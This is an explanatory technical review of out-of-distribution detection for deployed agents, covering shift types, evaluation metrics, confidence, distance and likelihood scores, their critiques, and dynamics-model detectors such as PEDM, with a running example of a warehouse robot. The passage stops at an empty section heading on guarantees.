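# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed AI agents, in single-agent and multi-agent systems

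## What it means for an agent to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing, while a machine-learning system is running, that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Researchers have studied it mostly for image classifiers. The task is harder for agents because they act as well as perceive. For example, a warehouse robot that steers by camera might be trained in a clean, well-lit hall, then get grease on its lens months after delivery. If its control software doesn't compare new images with the training images, the robot will keep driving, and the software will produce steering commands for a blurred aisle just as it did for a clear one.

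*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot with a dirty lens as an example of a fault with a pattern in time. Dust or a smudge makes a long run of readings wrong in the same way, rather than adding random errors. If a detector catches this, the robot can stop and call for someone to clean the lens. Similarly, a self-driving car could park at the side of the road.

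### The agent loop

At each time step, the warehouse is in some *state*, which includes the robot's position and speed and the locations of the shelves and people. The robot can't access the state directly, but receives an *observation*, here a camera image and a wheel-speed reading. Its *policy*, a rule usually implemented as a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, such as a steering angle. The warehouse then enters a new state, and the cycle repeats. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. An *episode* is a whole run from loading dock to shelf.

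The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Other agents fit the same loop. For a language model that books travel, the observation is the text it receives and the action is a message or a tool call. Other robots in the same aisles are part of this robot's environment, so a software update to them can change its transition probabilities too.

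What, then, is the training distribution of an agent? Write d(s) for the share of time the robot spends in state s during training, and π(a | s) for the probability that it takes action a there. A transition turns up in the training data with probability

d(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Each factor can change after deployment. If someone puts the robot in an annex it has never visited, d changes, though the wheels may respond as before. A wet floor changes P. The smudge can change the middle factor, because the frozen network now gets a different image in the same state and may steer differently. A change in either P or the middle factor soon changes d too, because a robot that steers or slides differently ends up in different places.

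In the formula, what counts as "normal" also depends on the policy. If a warehouse robot has learned to stay close to the left wall, most of the states in its record will be near that wall. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, use "occupancy" to mean the restricted region of states and actions that a policy normally visits. Retraining the policy changes its occupancy, even if the warehouse stays the same. For this reason, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, collect their normal data by running the agent's own finished policy.

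An image classifier typically doesn't influence its inputs, so mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy, by contrast, helps generate its own future inputs. For example, a robot with grease on its camera lens turns two degrees too far, photographs the aisle from a slightly odd angle, corrects badly, and fifty steps later may be facing a corner that appears nowhere in its training data. Both the grease and the corner now make its images unusual, and a detector has to work with their combined effect.

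### Kinds of shift

The vocabulary for changes in data comes from classification, so suppose the robot also carries a classifier that labels whatever is ahead of it. Let x be the image and y the correct label. P(x) is the distribution of images, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the image. The table follows the definitions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), with examples from the warehouse.

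| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | The developers photographed by day and the robot works at night. A dim pallet is still a pallet. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | The site switches from cartons to pallets, so one label becomes far more common. Each kind of object looks as it did. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | The site's managers decide that plastic strip curtains, until now "obstacle", count as "free passage". |

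Grease on the lens is a covariate shift for this classifier; Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images among its causes.

The steering policy's data, by contrast, contain no label y. Haider and colleagues observe that different policies can do equally well in sequential decision tasks. Two steering policies may, for example, pass a pallet on opposite sides, so there is no single correct action for P(y | x) to describe. Replacing the label with the agent's own action does not help, because the probability of an action given an image is just the policy, and a frozen policy stays the same even when the building changes.

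Nasvytis and colleagues therefore sort changes by the part of the loop they alter. A *sensory anomaly*, such as grease on the lens, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A *semantic anomaly*, such as a wet floor, changes the dynamics, which are given by the transition function P(s′ | s, a). The names deliberately echo the classifier terms, with sensory anomalies corresponding to covariate shift, but "semantic" here refers to the physics or other rules governing state transitions rather than to labels and their meaning. *DEEDEE* (2025), a later paper on detection for reinforcement learning, adopts both terms and gives changes in wind and gravity as examples of semantic anomalies.

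Researchers define "out of distribution" differently. Haider and colleagues reserve the term for severe changes to the dynamics and treat sensor noise as a separate, better-understood problem. Nasvytis and colleagues reply that a car in a hailstorm suffers both at once, with ice in front of its cameras and under its tyres, and that a good detector should catch either. In their work on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues use a wider definition that counts any departure from the training setup in any part of the loop, including execution faults, where the policy commands one action and the motors carry out another. Under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, a jammed wheel would presumably be semantic, since the same command now has a different result. The wide definition suits a deployed agent best, because its operator needs to know about all of these problems.

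The two kinds of anomaly have different causes, but a detector may be unable to tell them apart because it works from recorded observations and actions. If the image after a left turn does not match what usually follows, the floor may be slippery or the lens may be dirty, and the mismatch alone is not enough to determine which.

### Score, threshold and alarm

Detectors vary enormously on the inside, but they share a simple outer form. A detector gives each input, transition or episode an *OOD score*, a number that should be higher the less the data resemble the training data. It compares the score with a *threshold* and raises an alarm when the score reaches it. In symbols, with S for the score at step t and h for the threshold:

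alarm(t) = 1 if S(t) ≥ h, and 0 otherwise.

To be useful during a run, S(t) must use only what has already happened. A detector that scores transitions therefore has to wait one step after each action, until the next state is available.

The threshold comes from normal data because no one has a representative sample of faults that have yet to occur. Haider and colleagues split the record of normal runs in two, fit the detector on one part and set the threshold on the other. A fitted model tends to match its own fitting data unusually well, so a threshold taken from those scores would be too low. Nasvytis and colleagues decide in advance what share of normal episodes may trigger a false alarm, 1% in their experiments, and use the held-out scores to find the matching threshold. In the *OOD-RL-Bench* experiments of Mittag and colleagues, most detectors use a high percentile of the normal scores,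 while one uses the highest normal score recorded. Using the highest score helps limit false alarms, but a single odd transition can then raise the threshold.

To see how the usual measures work, suppose the robot makes five runs with a clean lens, and their highest scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Four runs with a smudged lens have highest scores of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The threshold is 5.5.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm. One clean run in five does, so it is 20%.
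- *Recall* is the share of cases the detector should catch that do set off an alarm. Three smudged runs in four do, so it is 75%.
- *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. Of the 20 possible pairs, the smudged run scores higher in 18, which gives 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and 1 is perfect.
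- *Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of the shift and the first alarm. If the smudge lands at step 40 and the three alarms come at steps 44, 48 and 52, the delays are 4, 8 and 12.

Moving the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.90 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but running one also requires a rule for when to raise an alarm, which, as Nasvytis and colleagues note, AUROC doesn't provide.

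The run the detector missed also complicates the average delay. A common convention is to treat a miss as an alarm at the end of the run. With runs of 200 steps, the missed run then contributes a delay of 160 steps and raises the average from 8 steps to 46. A long average delay can therefore mean that the detector is slow, or that it is quick but sometimes misses.

It also matters whether false positives are counted per run or per step. A 1% rate is modest per run but high per step, because if steps were independent, about 87% of clean 200-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but warehouse operators whose robots stop at every false alarm will still soon switch the detector off. Test protocols differ in which unit they use, among other things.

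Some changes barely move the score. One of the faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* shuffles the readings of selected sensors across time. This preserves each sensor's *marginal distribution*, the distribution of that one variable alone, but changes the *joint distribution*, which includes how the variables are related. A *latent shift* is a change in hidden variables, or in relations among observed ones, that leaves the data a given detector scores unchanged or nearly so. The shuffled readings are latent for a detector that checks each sensor separately but not for one that checks them together. If a shift leaves the distribution of all the monitored data exactly as it was, no detector limited to those data can do better than guessing.

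### Unfamiliar inputs and bad performance

A high OOD score indicates *novelty*, which means that the input is unfamiliar. The manager of a warehouse robot cares more about *failure*, which means that the robot does its job badly. Either can occur without the other. If the owners paint the shelves yellow, every image is new, but the robot may still deliver every box. A robot that has always clipped one corner of the hall where it trained fails there every time, even though nothing there is unfamiliar.

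Classifiers give the cleanest measurements of the gap between being out of distribution and being misclassified. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The point at which the photographs become "out of distribution" is arbitrary, and a detector that rejected all of them at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

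They then tested novelty detection under ideal conditions. Since they knew which images came from the unfamiliar sets, they could simulate a detector that never confused familiar with unfamiliar, and they counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had no label for, so that every answer on them was wrong, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered ones, such as blurred or brightened images. The share missed depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and it would be larger for a deployed system that receives mostly familiar inputs.

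Robots show the same gap. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports results on simulated manipulation tasks for π0, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. π0 succeeds 94.2% of the time under the original conditions, so roughly one attempt in seventeen fails even without a shift. Its success rate falls to 79.4% in the benchmark's noise condition and to 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changes. Both conditions depart from the original tasks, so a detector that measures only novelty could reasonably flag either. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of π0 with a different objective, and it succeeded 61.7% of the time under the same viewpoint change. The damage from a shift therefore depends on the policy as well as on the shift.

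Safety engineers have begun to give the different boundaries separate names. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases for software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The software can leave the operating conditions its designers intended, leave the training distribution while still inside those conditions, or leave the range of inputs on which the model works acceptably. For the warehouse robot, these might be a trip outdoors in the rain, a yellow shelf, and the corner it always clips. Haider and colleagues deal with the overlap by expecting a detector to raise an alarm for severe changes, which should hurt the agent's performance, but not for minor ones, which should leave it intact. They mostly study these two extremes, so it remains unclear whether a detector should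 flag the brightened photographs, which fall in between.

Another approach is to require more than novelty before raising an alarm. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that pure OOD detectors fire on any new situation, including those the robot can handle. Their system predicts a failure only if both the observations have been unfamiliar for a while and the policy's proposed actions have been unusually uncertain. They set both thresholds using successful runs, so "normal" means similar to a run that worked. They found that this separates real failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods did. However, if the smudged lens leads the policy to propose the same wrong turn every time, its actions will not look uncertain, and the system will not predict a failure.

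## Scoring single inputs by confidence, distance and likelihood

The simplest detectors score one input at a time with a network that someone has already trained. Suppose the warehouse robot's classifier labels whatever is ahead as a pallet, a person or free floor. The network first turns the camera image x into a list of numbers h(x), its *features*, which are the activations of its last hidden layer. A final layer turns the features into one number per class, the *logits* f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x). The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

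p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

A detector can compute its score from the model's probabilities, logits or features, or from a second model built for the purpose. Many papers give familiar inputs the higher score, but here a high score always means an unfamiliar input, with the sign reversed where necessary.

### Confidence and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of the class probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*. As an OOD score it becomes

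S(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x).

If the classifier gives "pallet" 98%, the score is 0.02. If it splits 40/35/25, the score is 0.60.

Softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence, because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence, though, and a detector only has to rank inputs, so the AUROC was still 0.90. Softmax confidence did much worse on a subtler change, with an AUROC of 0.61 when a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text was run on weblogs, which are written in a similar style. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their softmax confidence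 score as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) have the same gaps between them, so both give a top probability of 0.9995. The *energy score* keeps the size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

S(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x) / T),

where T is a constant, usually 1. The two sets of logits then score about −10 and −5, and the second counts as less familiar. In an example from the paper, a familiar photograph and a foreign image of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

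Papers on classifiers often report the share of foreign inputs a detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Subtracting that share from 100% gives recall at a 5% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues raised this recall from an average of 49% to 67% across six sets of foreign images by scoring inputs with energy instead of confidence. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the sets.

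Familiar images often have low energy, and Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers it, but the usual training loss doesn't guarantee low energy. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the loss.

Both scores fail when the network is confidently wrong on inputs far from its training data. The final layer is linear, so if glare doubles every feature, it roughly doubles the gap between the top two logits. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. The energy usually falls as well, so the more extreme image looks more familiar by both scores.

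### Distance between features

Another approach is to compare the features of a new input with those of the training inputs. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the standard version for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It needs the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together around those means. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest mean:

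S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has the effect of dividing the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of the normal data in that direction. Take a single class with two features, the speeds of the robot's left and right wheels, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The robot mostly drives straight, so the two speeds have a correlation of 0.9. Then

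Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1].

At (1, 1), both wheels turn somewhat faster than average, and the squared distance is (1 − 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or about 1.05. At (1, −1), one wheel is fast and the other slow, and the squared distance is (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. Both points lie √2 from the mean in ordinary distance, and each wheel's speed is unremarkable on its own. If the speeds follow a Gaussian distribution, about 59% of normal readings have a larger squared distance than (1, 1), but only one in 22,000 has a larger squared distance than (1, −1).

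The same division makes the score sensitive to errors in the estimated variance. In this example the variance along (1, −1) is only 0.1, so a small error in estimating it changes the distance a great deal. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues add a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ when the estimate is unstable. With λ = 0.1, the distance of (1, −1) falls from 20 to 10, while that of (1, 1) barely changes.

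Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms one elliptical cloud. If a robot has learned to pass a pallet on either side, its positions form two clouds. A detector that fits a single Gaussian to them puts the mean between the two, inside the pallet, and gives that position the lowest anomaly score.

A third weakness is that the score can correlate strongly with the length of the feature vector, so the detector can miss out-of-distribution inputs whose features are all small. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the means and covariance, which improved detection across the tasks and networks tested.

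*Nearest-neighbour distance* does away with the Gaussian. The operator stores the feature vectors of the training inputs, and the detector measures how far the new one is from the k-th closest:

S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Here z(x) is the feature vector, usually rescaled to length 1, and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest stored neighbour. A position inside the pallet now scores high because no training position is nearby. However, the method can also flag normal inputs that were rare in training. If k is 50 and the robot photographed some corner only 20 times in training, the 50th neighbour is a photo of somewhere else, so the corner may set off an alarm even though it is familiar.

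### Likelihood, reconstruction and disagreement

A *density model* estimates the probability density p(x) of the training data, which suggests the score S(x) = −log p(x). For text, the usual form is *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of n tokens is

S(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

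A short, strange instruction inside a long, ordinary document may barely raise the document's perplexity and so go unnoticed. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one token in a hundred has probability 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 2.08. Predictable text also has low perplexity, whether or not anything like it appeared in training.

Density is a poor measure of familiarity in high dimensions. Suppose a robot has 1,000 independent Gaussian sensor channels, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a normal reading is then close to 1,000. A fault that makes every channel report exactly its average gives a reading of length 0, which almost never occurs in normal operation. Yet the density of this reading is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a normal one, so a density-based detector gives it the lowest possible OOD score. Mahalanobis distance has the same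 flaw, because its square equals −2 log p(x) plus a constant for a single Gaussian. Neural density models can also assign high density to unfamiliar inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) lists the belief that foreign data must have low density as one of the field's errors.

An *autoencoder* compresses an input with one network, f, and rebuilds it with another, g. Its designers train it on normal data alone, in the hope that it will rebuild foreign data badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

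S(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

This can go wrong with the two wheel speeds. A linear autoencoder that compresses them to one number learns to keep their average, because that captures most of the variation. It rebuilds (1, −1) as (0, 0), with an error of 2. But it rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, even though both wheels are ten standard deviations too fast and the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 105. A more flexible autoencoder can rebuild more kinds of out-of-distribution data.

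An *ensemble* consists of M networks trained for the same job, typically on different random samples of the data. If ŷₘ is the output of network m and ȳ is the average output, the score is their disagreement:

S(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŷₘ − ȳ‖².

Training pushes the networks toward the same answer on familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. They may still agree on unfamiliar inputs because they usually share an architecture and most of their training data. For example, three networks might predict that a robot needs 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres to stop on a wet floor that looks like polished concrete. If the robot actually needs five metres, the networks' close agreement would not reveal the error.

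The scores differ widely in storage and computing time, which matters for a robot that must act many times a second.

| Score | Stored from training, besides the threshold | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Only the classifier | Almost none beyond the classifier's own pass |
| Mahalanobis distance | A mean per class and a covariance matrix, which has a million entries for 1,000 features | The classifier's pass, about a million multiplications, and a comparison with each mean |
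| Nearest-neighbour distance | Training features; a million vectors of 1,000 numbers fill about 4 gigabytes | The classifier's pass and a search, which an index can shorten |
| Likelihood, perplexity | A density model, or the language model itself | One pass through that model |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder | One pass through the autoencoder |
| Ensemble disagreement | M networks, or one network with M output heads | M passes, or one pass with M heads |

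### Where the methods stand in 2026

Most of these scores are years old but still in use, often with small fixes. The broadest recent comparison on images, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. Its new test set is 655 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, that turned out to belong to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which the original annotators had labelled an electric ray.

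Results depended heavily on how much the images differed from the training data. With the most accurate classifier and a 5% false positive rate, the best score for each test set had a recall of 98.8% on photographs of plants and 35% on the new set. No combination of the eight classifiers and 21 scores exceeded 35.6% recall on the new set. *Mahalanobis++* or a closely related score came first on six of the eight classifiers, though its lead was under three percentage points on the two classifiers for which Rozumnyi and colleagues quote margins. On the older test sets, the best score varied from set to set. These figures somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because the researchers picked the best score after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one beforehand.

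Detectors can do worse on other kinds of shift and data. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on five types of shift and found that they were good at spotting new classes but inconsistent on the other types. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, covers 264 combinations of task and model. Distance scores were the strongest family of detectors, but the best distance score for each combination reached an AUROC of only 0.553 on average.

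### The case against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distance measures whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual, and uncertainty measures whether the choice between known labels is difficult. Either can be high for a normal input and low for an out-of-distribution one, so better formulas for these scores may not be enough.

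Training a classifier only rewards features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. No other score computed from the same features could have done much better where they overlap.

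Even when the features distinguish foreign inputs from normal ones, fitting a detector to normal data doesn't show which features matter. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this by using the foreign data to choose the most useful directions in feature space. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one foreign dataset often made detection worse on another. Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with models that compare images with text. When they supplied the names of the actual foreign objects, recall on their new set reached 94% for the best model. With the best list of names they could prepare without that knowledge, recall reached only 49%.

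Uncertainty scores can flag normal inputs and miss foreign ones. A photograph containing both a pallet and a person, for example, is hard to label but normal. Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could separate ImageNet photographs that show several classes from foreign photographs, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. In text, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. But at a 5% false positive rate, its uncertainty scores detected less than 5% of the inputs from one foreign dataset and less than 8% from another. Flagging inputs at random would detect 5%.

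Ensembles are supposed to help by isolating *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still says that OOD detection requires an accurate estimate of it. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate. With unlimited normal data, only one set of network parameters would remain plausible, and the uncertainty would vanish for every input, including OOD ones. In their small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as they added training data.

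The same argument applies to density models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of normal data estimates only the denominator. Suppose normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the normal data flags both tails, including the negative tail, where OOD data are rarest. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a model with its mean moved far to the left fits the normal data badly but detects OOD data better, with an AUROC approaching 0.92.

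Adding out-of-distribution examples to training supplies some of the missing information, but only about inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as out-of-distribution, but not hamsters and mice.

The best reply to this critique is that operators mainly need to know when a system is about to make a mistake. Guérin and colleagues proposed judging monitors on that basis three years earlier, and uncertainty does better by that standard. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on photographs in ten classes and 0.87 on photographs in a hundred. An alarm over a photograph with both a pallet and a person may also be useful, since the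 robot ought to slow down. The ratio that Li and colleagues want depends on the distribution of future faults, which no one knows. An imperfect score can still add something to other safeguards. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) raised the recall of a language-model safety classifier from 39% to 45% by adding two such scores.

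This reply justifies using the scores only as fallible warnings. It does not address a dog that the network confidently labels a cat, where the input is out-of-distribution and the label is wrong.

Some apparent failures come from flawed tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a "foreign" class, memos, that was also in the detector's training data. Removing the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with access to labelled foreign examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched its performance.

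### From classifiers to agents

Reinforcement-learning agents don't always produce class probabilities. A *Q-network*, for instance, estimates the total future reward from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Some policies do output action probabilities, but a low probability for every action doesn't always mean the input is unfamiliar. A robot that can pass a pallet equally well on either side may give each route 50%, even in a familiar aisle.

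In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) therefore used disagreement about future reward. They trained an agent to get around a wall in a 12-by-4 grid, from a random position in the left half to a random goal in the right half. They then tested it with the sides swapped, so that it started on the right and its goal was on the left. The agent had visited the right half during training, but never with a goal on the left.

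The best method gave one Q-network ten output heads and showed each training example to each head with a probability of 20%. The score was the variance of the heads' estimates for the chosen action. Throughout 10,000 training episodes, the average variance was higher in the mirrored grid than in the original. Adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to the heads widened the gap. Another method, which ran a single network ten times with a few neurons randomly switched off, was unreliable because at some points in training it gave the original grid the higher uncertainty.

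The result is encouraging, but Sedlmeier and colleagues compared averages over 30 runs in one tiny environment and did not measure how often a threshold would raise false alarms or miss a mirrored run. Their shift was also easy for a single-input score to detect, because the goal's position alone made every mirrored state new.

Many of an agent's problems don't make any single input look unusual. On a wet floor, the robot may turn too little and end up in a position it has often visited. The images before and after the turn are both normal, and only the change between them is wrong. If the camera feed lags by half a second, every image is still a real image of the warehouse. Two robots may each be in an ordinary place yet be on course to collide. Hodge and colleagues say that OOD detection has to cover interactions between agents and the dynamics of the environment as well as the distribution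 of the data.

The same formulas can accept more than one observation. Mittag and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector can take a whole transition as its input, with the state, action and next state joined into one vector. If the two correlated features are now the commanded turn and the actual turn, a skid can produce a point like (1, −1), which scores 20. However, a covariance matrix describes only linear relations, and the effect of a steering command usually depends nonlinearly on speed, load and position.

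## Scoring transitions with a model of the environment

When a robot drives on a wet floor, its individual states can look normal while the transitions between them are abnormal. For example, the policy may command a 10° turn and the robot may turn only 6°, though turns of both sizes were common in training.

Detecting this directly requires an estimate of the transition function P(s′ | s, a). Positions and speeds are continuous, so the robot almost never repeats a state exactly, and a table of past transitions can't provide this estimate. The usual solution is to train a neural network, called a *dynamics model*, on normal transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. The OOD score is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one.

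Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested an early version of this idea on reinforcement-learning agents. Their *recurrent* networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, predicted each observation from earlier observations but not from the agent's actions. Five networks each drew eight predictions, and the score was the average absolute error. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for sensor faults in six of seven simulated environments, but 0.78 to 0.87 for changed dynamics, such as wind, altered gravity or weaker motors. The detector raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use.

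### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

In 2023, Haider and colleagues added the action as an input in their *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which set the state of the art for detecting changed dynamics. For each environment, they recorded 50 episodes of the trained policy and used 45 to train five networks. Each network started from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the transitions, drawn with replacement.

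The networks output a mean μ and a variance σ² for every feature of the next state. For one feature, the training loss is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²).

Predicting a large variance shrinks the second term but increases the first, so the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the noise in the data. This noise is *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness that more data would not remove. Disagreement among the five networks reflects epistemic uncertainty.

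After the agent acts, each network draws 200 samples from its predicted distribution, which gives 1,000 possible next states. Write ŝ′(b, k) for sample k from network b, and D for the number of state features. The score is the smallest error among the samples:

S = min over b, k of (1/D) Σᵢ (ŝ′ᵢ(b, k) − s′ᵢ)².

If the sampled headings for the 10° command run from 7° to 13°, a real turn of 10.8° is very close to one of them and scores almost zero. The skid to 6° is 1° from the nearest sample, so it scores about 1.

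With the minimum, a transition counts as normal if just one prediction is good. This is useful when an action has several normal outcomes, such as when a carton the robot nudges may slide or tip over. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum in all their scenarios. With enough samples, at least one would be close to almost any outcome, even an abnormal one, but they saw no sign of this with 200 samples per network.

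They also tried scoring by the variance of the predictions, which did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.74. The variance is a limited signal here because it doesn't depend on the actual next state. Scoring by the likelihood of the actual next state came closer to PEDM, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.95, but fell behind most clearly in the environment with the most state features.

Haider and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in the five held-out episodes. This was reasonable in three environments but too high in the fourth, where episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200, so they contained more unusually large errors. In that environment, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.60 with this threshold and 0.83 with the average normal score as the threshold. But the average is a poor threshold for a deployed robot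 because many normal steps exceed it.

### What PEDM detects

The tests used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), pushing an object with a robot arm (Pusher) and reaching for a target (Reacher). At a random moment in each episode, Haider and colleagues made one change that lasted until the end. They altered the mass of the body parts, multiplied the actions by a constant, added a constant or random noise to the actions, or applied a steady force to one body part. Severe changes altered the original values by up to 100%, and minor ones by 1%.

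| AUROC | PEDM | Nearest neighbour, transitions | Nearest neighbour, states | Danesh and Fern's predictor | PEDM, minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

All columns except the last are for severe changes. The comparison may be unfair to the older predictor, because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its original results.

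The benefit of a dynamics model is clearest in CartPole. The policy was good enough to keep the pole up despite the disturbances, so the states stayed ordinary and a detector that used only states did no better than chance. PEDM detected that the cart was responding abnormally to the policy's commands. In HalfCheetah, nearest-neighbour distance did just as well as PEDM without a dynamics model.

Reward in CartPole fell by only 2% under the severe changes. Haider and colleagues want detectors to raise an alarm when performance suffers, so it's debatable whether a detector should have flagged these changes. An operator might still want to know that the policy is compensating for a fault, since it may not be able to do so for long.

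In their work on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues compared otherwise identical detectors with and without the action as an input. Including the action raised the average AUROC by only 0.01, but made the first alarm come about six steps earlier. Their policies nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the action added little information beyond the state. They suggest that the action may matter more for policies that vary their choices.

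### A guarantee and its limits

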